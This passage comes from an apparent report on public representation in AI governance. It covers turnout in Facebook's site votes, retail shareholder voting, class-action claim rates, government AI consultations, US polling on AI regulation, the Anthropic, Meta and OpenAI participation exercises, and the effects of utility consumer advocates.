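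One reading is that users did not care. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and public policy, wrote that the company had publicised the December vote by email and in news feeds, and that the media had covered it widely. The subject was also dull. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 2009 that comparing the new terms with the old ones took an hour of eye-strain. Only two of the eleven later proposals open to comment attracted the 7,000 comments needed for a vote.

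The other reading is that Facebook had made voting pointless and hard to notice. Engelmann and colleagues collected 5,269 user comments from around the December vote and used software to group them by the words they shared. Many people complained that they had not heard about the vote in time. Some had found Facebook's message in a spam folder the day after voting closed. One user had spent six days telling friends about the vote and estimated that over 99% of them had not known about it. Facebook could have publicized the vote better, since an experiment on 61 million users had shown that its messages measurably raised turnout in the 2010 American congressional elections. It had also cut the comment period to one or two weeks for some proposals.

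These comments come from people who found the right page, so they cannot show what everyone else thought. Many were copied declarations about copyright that had little to do with the proposal. But the 30% rule would have discouraged even a user who knew about the vote and cared about it. Her vote could change the outcome only if about 318 million people took part, about 475 times the actual number, so p, the standard model's term for the probability that one vote changes the outcome, was practically zero.

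The rule also gave users who supported the changes a reason not to vote. Facebook was going to adopt the package if turnout fell short, so a vote in favour could only bring the threshold closer and put the package at risk. The 88% vote against the changes is therefore weak evidence of what users as a whole wanted. If only one user in five had opposed the changes, opponents would have had to be about 30 times as likely to vote as supporters to produce that result. That ratio is large, but not absurd given that supporters had nothing to gain by voting.

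Nearly twice as many people voted in December as in June, perhaps because the right to vote was at stake. However, Facebook also emailed users in December, which Silicon Republic had criticised it for not doing in June, so better publicity may explain some or all of the increase.

Many more people commented when it took less effort. Before the June vote, the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website with a ready-made objection that users could paste onto Facebook's page. This got the proposal past the 7,000 comments needed to force a vote, or about one user in 130,000. One person could therefore trigger a vote, but he could not get 30% of Facebook's 900 million users to take part in it.

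### Small shareholders when voting gets harder

The brokers' records that Brav and colleagues used are better suited to finding causes because the same people appear in them repeatedly. The holders of 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted at least once in three years.

American companies may send shareholders either a full paper packet with a ballot or a one-page notice that directs them to a website. Shareholders who receive only the notice cannot readily vote by post or telephone. Investors who have asked for paper or email get it regardless of the company's choice, so a switch from packets to notices affects only the other shareholders.

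Turnout in this group fell from roughly 9% to 6% after such a switch. It dropped by 45 percentage points among those who had voted by post or telephone the year before, while those who had voted online carried on as before. Investors who had chosen their own delivery method did not change their behaviour either, so news about the company is unlikely to have caused the drop. Nearly half of the previous postal and telephone voters gave up because of a small inconvenience. It is unlikely that they had become satisfied with the management, or suspicious of it, in the same month that the paper ballot disappeared.

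Making voting easier had much less effect on investors who did not usually vote. When companies sent them packets with a ballot and a prepaid envelope instead of notices, their turnout rose from about 6% to 10%. The main obstacle for them may be deciding how to vote, which a prepaid envelope does not make easier.

Investors were also more likely to vote when they had more at stake, but the effect on any one person was small. An investor who doubled her holding in a company became 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote there. Retail investors voted 46% of their shares on mergers and acquisitions, compared with 31% on proposals in general. Habit seems to matter more. Brav and colleagues found that the size of an account's holding and the meeting in question explained only 4% of the variation in turnout. Adding the identity of the account holder raised this to 79%, though part of the increase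 is a statistical artefact, because the typical account holds only two companies' shares. Even so, most investors seem to be either habitual voters or habitual non-voters. Among accounts that owned less than a billionth of a company, 2.7% voted. An elected body for AI users could likewise end up answering to the same few per cent of them every year.

### Compensation that people have to claim

Voters share the benefits of a good result with everyone else, whereas someone who claims compensation keeps the money. If free-riding were the only obstacle to participation, nearly everyone entitled to money would claim it. American class actions can be used to test this, because a settlement often requires each customer to send in a form to be paid.

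The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven firms that administer class action settlements to hand over their records. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) analyses 149 cases, mostly from 2013 to 2015. In the median case that required a claim form, 9% of the people notified sent one in. The average weighted by the number of people notified was lower, at 4%, because response rates were lower in the largest cases.

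The amount of money made little difference to how many people filed claims. The average claim rate was 6% where the typical payment was under $10 and 7% where it was over $200. Many people probably never learned the amount. About a third of the notices gave no estimate, and in ten cases with suitable data, recipients opened only 14% of the emails.

The size of the payment mattered more when administrators posted cheques without requiring a claim form. Recipients cashed 55% of these cheques overall, 39% when the typical payment was under $10 and about 80% when it was over $50, though these figures rest on only 18 cases. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer advocacy group, concluded that people want the money and that the paperwork puts them off. That is probably right, but the FTC did not run an experiment, and companies that can post cheques may have better records of their customers. Claim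 rates also varied by type of notice, averaging 10% for mailed packets, 6% for postcards and 3% for emails, though other differences between the cases may explain this too. Postcards with a detachable claim form did as well as packets.

Distrust probably also played a part. In a separate study, the FTC showed sample settlement emails to a voluntary internet panel. Fewer than half of the respondents recognised that the email concerned a settlement or refund rather than a promotion. A shorter version made the next steps clearer but also made people more suspicious. An AI developer that emailed its users a link to a ballot could run into the same problem.

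Class members can also object to a settlement, which is closer to monitoring because it contests a decision that affects everyone in the class. Only 0.0003% of the people notified objected, and another 0.01% opted out so that they could sue separately. Free-riding would explain why claims were so much more common than objections, but objecting also requires putting an argument to a court, and many people may have thought the settlement fair.

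Claim rates can be much higher. Authors led by Andrea Bartz sued Anthropic for collecting pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, according to MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026). Claims covered 54% of the eligible works eleven days before the deadline and 91.3% in the end, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement was worth about $3,100 a book before fees, and authors had professional organisations to tell them about it.

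However, only some of the pirated works qualified. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the pirated collections held around seven million works, but the settlement excluded foreign books and those without an American copyright registration, and only 482,460 works were eligible. The 91.3% also counts books rather than people. In March, 99,450 claims covered 264,809 works, so claimants had more than one book at stake on average. The record does not show how much of the response was due to the money and how much to the organisations, and most AI users have no such payment to claim and no such organisation.

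### Government consultations on AI

Governments regularly ask the public to comment on AI policy in writing, which takes more effort than voting or filing a claim. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations. The United States asked whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the models. Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI use.

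| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Responses per million people, roughly | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published |

The American government announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the official gazette. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. About a third of the individuals who responded gave no name. Colombia's ministry posted a link to a form on its website and social media but did not attach the plan it was asking about, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Only one of the 73 responses was classed as coming from a private individual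 rather than a university, company or other organisation.

Australia allowed more time and held meetings, which 549 people attended, most of them at one online town hall. Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who the attendees were. The consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. That scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment. Three countries are too few to tell whether the higher response was due to the time allowed, the publicity or the scandal.

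The governments differed in what they did with the comments. American officials said they had listened, but Aaronson and Moreno found no account of how the comments had affected the final report. Colombia's ministry told them that its staff had analysed the comments and used them to improve the plan, but it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no indication of what had changed. Australia published a summary of the submissions and set up a temporary group of experts, partly because submissions had asked for specialised oversight.

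Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which answered suggestions from contributors including a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. The individual's case also shows how a consultation differs from a vote, since one good argument can change a policy even if only a few hundred people write in. Australia's 510 responses may therefore be enough to find the main objections, but they cannot establish how many Australians share them.

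People may also stay silent because they expect officials to ignore them. On average across OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. It is sensible for people who expect to be ignored to turn down the invitation, even if they care a great deal about AI.

### Telling the explanations apart

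Low turnout could be due to apathy, free-riding, distrust or satisfaction. To tell these apart, an organiser has to change one thing at a time and see who responds.

| Reason for staying away | Change that should bring people in |
|---|---|
| Apathy | Responding takes less time, or each person has more to lose |
| Free-riding | People learn that nobody else has yet done the job |
| Distrust of the organiser | An independent body runs the vote and counts it |
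| Satisfaction | The company proposes something they dislike |

An AI developer could test the first three cheaply. It could invite 400,000 randomly chosen users to vote on a policy, in four groups of 100,000. The first group would get an ordinary invitation. The second would get a ballot that takes a minute to complete, the third would be told that hardly anyone had responded so far (if that was true), and the fourth would get a ballot run by an outside organisation. If 1% of the first group voted and 1.2% of another did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

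All four groups would have to vote under the same rules. If only the outside organisation's ballot were binding, higher turnout there might mean that people trusted the organiser or simply that their votes now counted. A 30% turnout threshold like Facebook's would also spoil the test for free-riding, because hearing that few others had voted would give people a reason to give up, whereas a free-rider should vote when she learns that nobody else has.

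Satisfaction is harder to test this way, because an unpopular proposal also gives people more to lose, so it would draw out apathetic people as well as those who had been content. The simplest method is to ask non-voters what they would have chosen. Little can be inferred without their answers. In Facebook's December vote, known opponents made up 0.06% of active users and known supporters less than 0.01%, so the true level of opposition could have been almost anything.

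More votes would not necessarily have solved this, because the 668,872 voters had selected themselves. A random sample of that size would have measured opinion to within a tenth of a percentage point. Even a random sample of 1,000 users would have been a better guide than the vote to what Facebook's users wanted, if all of them had answered.

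## Surveys and deliberative panels: how far the groups disagree

Surveys reach people who would never have volunteered an opinion, so they largely avoid the self-selection that made Facebook's user votes hard to interpret. Pollsters can also break down the answers by group, as a first test of whether users, workers and the public want different things from AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

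### Rules, tests and disclosure

Americans agree most about information and testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted an independent review before release. Fewer, 80%, would let the federal government block a risky system.

When the polling company Gallup asked who should do the testing, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself, Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Uchida (2025) in *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*.

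Support for regulation in general depends on what alternative the question offers, as two large surveys from the summer of 2026 show when compared with Gallup's. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers 1,320 adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154, whom a market research firm recruited online to fill quotas rather than at random.

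| Survey | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether AI safety should be subject to rules at all | 97% for rules |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI | 68%, 22% and 8% |
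| Rutgers, 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

The wording of the alternatives may explain much of the difference between 80% and 59%, because "promoting innovation" is more attractive than "as fast as possible with fewer rules". Gallup also did not say which rules it meant, so respondents could imagine the ones they liked. None of the four questions included a downside for the respondent, such as a higher subscription price or a six-month wait for a better model.

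*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question suggested that it might give China the lead. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found almost three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the first figure is close to other pollsters' findings.

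People disagree, however, about who should make the rules. In Gallup's survey, 54% wanted the government to make them and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules. Many people trust neither. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

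These figures are compatible with public support for a third party, but they are not evidence of it. The answers Vigers and Lall report do not include a body chosen by users or citizens, and people who distrust the government might distrust an unfamiliar council even more.

Survey answers depend on the wording even for the apparently simple choice between federal and state regulation. When Annenberg asked in the spring of 2026 which should take the lead, 52% said the federal government and 15% said the states. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Half of voters would allow this until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would allow it indefinitely. The two results are compatible, but lobbyists on opposing sides could each quote one alone as evidence of public support.

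### Users and non-users

Annenberg's survey is especially useful here because it breaks down every answer by how often respondents had used AI in the past month. Heavy users are those who had used it many times or almost every day, and light users are those who had used it once or a few times.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
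| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Opposes new data centres in the area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| AI will be bad for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| AI's overall effect on the country will be bad | 54% | 40% | 29% |

Only 253 respondents were non-users. Allowing for the weighting, a difference of less than about nine points between them and heavy users could easily be chance. The eight-point gap on regulation may therefore not be real, but the 25-point gap on AI's overall effect almost certainly is. Heavy users are much more hopeful about AI than non-users, but most still want the government to do more about it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* similarly reports 60% in favour of more regulation, with support from both users and non-users.

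An earlier Gallup survey found an even wider gap in general attitudes. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71% of people who used generative AI every day regarded AI as just another advance that humans would learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. A single survey cannot show whether using AI reassures people or people who already like AI use it more.

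Other evidence suggests that people who are more familiar with AI do not always approve of it more. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 or over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in one year.

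US adults as a whole have also grown more concerned about AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the figures were 37% and 18% (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

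The surveys give little support to the idea that users and the public conflict over the pace of development, though this seemed the issue most likely to divide them, since users get the new models. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, and only 2% said it was too slow. About half of adults used chatbots. Even if everyone who answered "too slowly" was a chatbot user, they would make up only about one user in 25. At least a quarter of users must have answered "too quickly", because there were too few non-users to account for the full 63%.

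A user who thinks AI in general is moving too fast may still want the next version of the product she pays for. Pollsters would have to ask about a particular delay to find out. The share of people who say AI is moving "too quickly" also depends on the poll. YouGov found 71%, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly".

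"User" is also a less clear-cut category than a separate seat for users would require. Half of American adults were non-users in Pew's survey, which asked about chatbots, but only a fifth were in Annenberg's, which asked about any use of AI in the past month. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer, and the proportion of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If only current users could vote for the seat, some people would have gained or lost a vote within half a year.

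### Workers, experts, parties and countries

Surveys provide more evidence on what workers fear than on what they want done. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of respondents were worried about losing their own work or hours to AI. Excluding people who were not working, the share is about 41%, and it varies little with AI use (46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users).

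Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of the company's research, states instead that workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely to fear displacement. Both findings may be right. People who use AI at work every day probably do the kind of work it can take over, whereas Annenberg's heavy users include people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

Neither finding shows whether exposed workers want different rules from everyone else. Annenberg reports its results by party, AI use and age but not by occupation, so its tables cannot show whether translators want slower releases than plumbers do. A pollster could find out by asking respondents for their job titles and matching these to an existing index of exposure to AI, such as the International Labour Organization's. There is broad support for helping workers adapt. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of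 3,152 adults, 66% favoured on-the-job training in AI skills, though support might be lower if respondents were told who would pay for it.

Experts differ from the public in much the same way as heavy users differ from non-users. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Job losses were expected by 39% of experts and 64% of the public. But the two groups held similar views on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that it would be too weak than that it would go too far. A panel of laypeople might therefore expect less from the technology than a panel of experts, but it would not necessarily want stricter regulation.

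Political party can divide people more than AI use does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. That 22-point gap compares with an eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users. Rutgers found a much smaller party gap on strict regulation, 62% to 57%, perhaps because its question did not ask people to judge the government's record. A body with equal numbers of users, workers and citizens could still be badly unbalanced if most of its members belonged to one party.

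Party opinions can also change quickly. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence had barely changed. The presidency changed hands in that period, and it is hard to think of anything AI did that harmed Democrats and benefited Republicans enough to explain the shift. A representative of either party's voters who simply followed the polls would have reversed her position, although those voters' stake in AI had probably changed very little.

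Differences between countries may be even larger. In Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed, including South Korea, where the figure was 16%. Gallup's research in 37 countries found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in the West.

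This matters because most users live outside the United States. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, which is fewer than 120 million people, or roughly a tenth of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claims. A council that mirrored American opinion would probably be too pessimistic to represent many users elsewhere. But international surveys mostly measure hopes and fears, and a Korean who is excited about AI may want independent tests as much as a worried American does.

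### How a paid panel reduces apathy

Most people answer a poll without having studied the subject. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Users may know more about what they want from a chatbot, but they are no better prepared than the public to judge a safety report.

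A deliberative panel gives a small group time to learn about an issue. The organisers invite people at random and choose among those who accept, so that the panel resembles the population. They pay the members to attend, give them briefing papers and let them question experts. The members discuss the issue in small groups before they vote or write recommendations.

The hypothetical user who stood to lose $10 from a developer's weaker data protection would have had to spend $45 worth of time on an objection with almost no chance of success. She could instead sit on a panel of 101 people whose majority decision the developer has promised to follow. If each of the other 100 members is equally likely to vote either way, they will split evenly about 8% of the time, and her vote will then decide the outcome. Her own expected gain from voting is therefore 80 cents, compared with a millionth of a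 dollar from objecting.

That is still far below $45, so if she cared only about herself, more influence would not be enough. A $45 fee would be enough, because it covers her time. Her influence matters more if she also cares about other people, since an 8% chance of saving all users $12 billion is worth almost $1 billion to them. Three hours of the whole panel's time would cost only about $4,500.

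The 8% figure is for a favourable case. If each of the others had a 60% chance of voting for the same option, the chance of an even split would fall to about 1%. The chance of one vote affecting the outcome would be lower still if the company could ignore the result. Members also earn the fee by attending, even if they pay no attention, though a member who has read nothing will find this harder to hide in a group of ten than in an online survey.

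Apathy can still affect who joins a citizens' panel, because usually only a few per cent of those invited accept. Organisers can correct for age, sex and education, but those who accept may still be unusually interested in the subject or unusually trusting of whoever invited them.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train it. The sample for *Collective Constitutional AI* roughly matched the population, but the organisers screened for people with some familiarity with AI. Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not meet, as members of a full deliberative panel would.

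Polis groups participants who tend to vote alike, and here it found two groups. The organisers favoured statements that both groups accepted, using a score that is roughly one group's rate of agreement multiplied by the other's. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A statement that 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one support also has 80% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. This scoring stops the larger group from imposing its rules on the smaller one. But a rule that 95% of the small group wants and 80% of the large group rejects scores 0.19 too, so the method also drops rules that only the minority needs.

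The two groups agreed on most statements. The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Participants disagreed about whether to prioritise marginalised communities and whether to put individual liberty before collective welfare, and the public's constitution left out statements that did either.

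Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution for its products, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

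### Meta's community forums

Meta came closer to the deliberative model. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys a sample of people before and after they deliberate. A control group answers the same surveys without deliberating, so the researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality at the first forum in 2022. A second forum in October 2023 covered how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

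Majorities accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could act like a human, as long as users were told. Disclosure seems to have made agreement easier, as it did in the American polls. Meta treated the results as advice. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced another forum, on AI agents, with several companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing the work among several companies should make it harder for any one of them to steer the questions, though it does not help with topics that all of them would rather avoid.

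### OpenAI's survey on its model rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its published set of rules for how its models should behave. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They worked alone and did not read the Model Spec.

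To compare their views with the rules, OpenAI had one of its AI models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, regardless of the Model Spec's rules.

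A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how much the same participants disagreed. It turned their comments into about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, and scored new answers against them. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking of two answers about 75% of the time, but an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. An average opinion can be fairly easy to predict even if many people do not share it.

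LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a change to its rules on political content for broad audiences but rejected proposals on political content tailored to particular people and on erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged single answers and could not see the effect of millions of them. Persuasive messages tailored to individual voters could manipulate an election at scale, even though any one message may be harmless. This is a good reason to reject a popular proposal, but OpenAI could also have put it to the participants, who might have changed their minds.

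### Who chooses the question

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) object mainly to companies' control over public participation. Companies decide who takes part, what participants discuss and which of their recommendations are feasible. They tend to consult people quickly and on narrow points rather than on what to build, and may leave out whatever would disrupt the business. OpenAI's later exercise fits this description well. OpenAI selected the requests, and it says that rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to change.

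All three companies asked how a chatbot should talk, but not how soon a company should report a break-in, which tests it should complete before a release, or who should be able to stop it. The exercises therefore show that ordinary people can give useful advice on chatbot behavior, but they do not test whether a panel could monitor a developer.

Cohen and Suzor's second complaint is that a search for consensus can hide conflict. Participants may agree because the people who would have objected did not take part, or because some participants felt less entitled to speak. The agreed text then does not show that anyone lost. Cohen and Suzor would keep panels but want people outside them to be able to challenge the result, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information.

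The organisers' best reply is to publish the disagreements. Hitzig and colleagues released one set of criteria with all the conflicts left in, and a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria for each request. They warn that the shorter set often reflects the participants' dominant views. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context or criticise patriarchal power. The shorter set includes criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. It omits the religious context, but anyone can see in the full set that someone asked for it.

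Publication addresses the complaint about hidden conflict fairly well but does much less about control, because a Senegalese women's group that found the discarded criteria could not make OpenAI reconsider them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company is still investing in collective alignment, but investing does not commit it to following the results.

Deliberation also gives power to whoever writes the briefing. A panel told that a delay will hold up a cancer drug may vote differently from one told about the Medicare breach, and both accounts could be true. An organiser could measure the briefing's influence by giving half the groups a briefing from the developer and half a briefing from its critics, then bringing the groups together to discuss what they were told.

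A modest reform would let the panel choose some of its own questions, require the company to answer each recommendation in public, and bring the members back to hear the answers. Members could then say whether the company's reasons for rejecting a recommendation had persuaded them. OpenAI's participants could not do this because the company did not check its final proposals with them.

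## Statistical studies: consumer advocates and worker directors in other industries

Surveys and panels can show what people want from a company, but not whether it treats them better once they have a representative. Economists have measured the effects of representation for two groups. American electricity customers have had official representatives since the 1970s, and German employees have elected company directors for even longer.

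### What a consumer advocate does

An electric utility usually has a local monopoly, so a state commission sets its prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The commission works out the company's costs, adds a return on shareholders' investment, and divides the total among households, shops and factories. A small change in the return can be worth millions of dollars to the company but only a few dollars to a household, so hardly any household would pay a lawyer to argue about it.

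In most states, utility customers are now represented by a consumer advocate, a public office with its own lawyers and expert witnesses, separate from the utility commission. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that have created one since 1970. The governor appoints the head of the office in 15 of these states and the attorney general does so in seven. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. The money is public, and many states recover it through a charge on the utilities.

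The advocate receives everything the utility files, may present evidence and question witnesses, and can appeal to the courts, but it has no vote on the outcome. It has influence because commissioners must base their decision on the evidence and give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. Fremeth and colleagues note that British regulators face weaker requirements of this kind, so an equally funded British advocate might achieve less.

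Paying for representation does not guarantee that households get it. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), a policy brief from Ivey Business School, describes how Ontario, which had no public advocate, had its energy regulator use levies on utilities to pay the costs of groups that took part in hearings. Large industrial and commercial customers still dominated, according to the brief. Households need an organisation before they can claim legal costs, and industrial customers already had organisations of their own.

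### The effect on utilities' returns

Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major rate cases of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Commissions allowed shareholders an average return of 13.5%. In states with a consumer advocate, the return was 0.45 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. An average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, so the reduction was worth $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. Spread evenly over all customers, it took $6.12 a year off the average household's bill. Even an office that cost $2 million would pay for itself by lowering one average utility's return by this much.

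The estimate includes a correction because utilities mostly choose when to ask for higher prices. In any given year, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case if its state had an advocate. Companies that expect stiff opposition seem to wait until they have a strong case, which makes decisions in those states look more generous than they would be if every company had to file. Without the correction, the estimated effect is 0.33 points.

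States choose whether to have an advocate, which is harder to correct for. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that states were more likely to create one when fuel costs were rising and when Democrats controlled the government but were unsure of re-election. Abolishing an office is harder than reversing a policy, so a government that expected to lose power could create an advocate to protect consumers after it left. But a state with such politics might have become tougher on utilities even without an advocate.

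Fremeth and colleagues therefore compared each state with itself before and after it created an advocate, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between states. But their list of offices shows that only 16 states created one after 1980, when the data begin, and 12 of those had done so by 1984, so those 12 have at most four earlier years to compare. The method also does not remove the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

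The study also used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. This raised the estimated effect to 0.83 points. The larger figure is valid only if states with an ombudsman have no other reason to be strict with utilities, but the study suggests that such states may be more sympathetic to consumers. According to Holburn and Vanden Bergh, Holburn and Spiller's earlier *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (2002) found a reduction of between 0.19 and 0.37 points during the 1980s. Advocates probably lowered returns by a few tenths of a point.

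### Did households gain at the expense of business?

The commission also divides the bill among customers, so a household can gain at a factory's expense as well as at the utility's. Fremeth and colleagues found that utilities charged households 1.38 times as much per unit of electricity as other customers, and that advocates reduced this ratio by 0.12. That saves the average household $42 a year, about seven times as much as it gains from the utility's lower returns. The calculation holds the utility's average price constant, so business customers pay for the entire $42 saving.

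On these figures, advocates mostly moved costs from one group of customers to another. But the $42 figure depends on only three states, California, Tennessee and Wyoming, which created their offices between 1990 and 2007, and the study warns against relying on it. Holburn and Spiller found the opposite for the 1980s, when having an advocate was associated with higher household prices relative to industrial ones. They thought industrial users, who were better organised, had more influence over the advocate. The later study also counted shops and offices as business customers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

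| Study | Comparison | Utilities' returns | Households compared with business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holburn and Spiller | States with and without an advocate, 1980s | 0.19 to 0.37 points lower | Prices rose relative to industry's |
| Fremeth and colleagues | The same, 1980 to 2007 for returns and 1990 to 2007 for prices | 0.45 points lower | Prices fell relative to business's |

### Settlements in Florida

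Florida's consumer advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, negotiated many of its results directly with utility companies. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild 2006) covers 233 decisions about electricity, gas and telephone companies' revenue between 1976 and 2002. The office had about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, compared with the state utility commission's 386 staff and $27 million. It settled over 30% of the cases about whether a company was earning too much, usually just before the hearing, and the commission almost always approved the settlement.

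These settlements produced more than three quarters of the price cuts in such cases, measured in dollars. The average cut was seven times as large with a settlement as without one. Settling may not have caused all of this difference, since an office with 15 people has good reason to concentrate on the cases with the most money at stake.

Littlechild (2007), in *The Bird in Hand*, tried to work out what the commission would have done without each of 14 electricity settlements. The settlements were worth over $3 billion to customers, and he judged that customers might not have received up to three quarters of this without them. He based these judgements, which he admits are subjective, on the commission's records.

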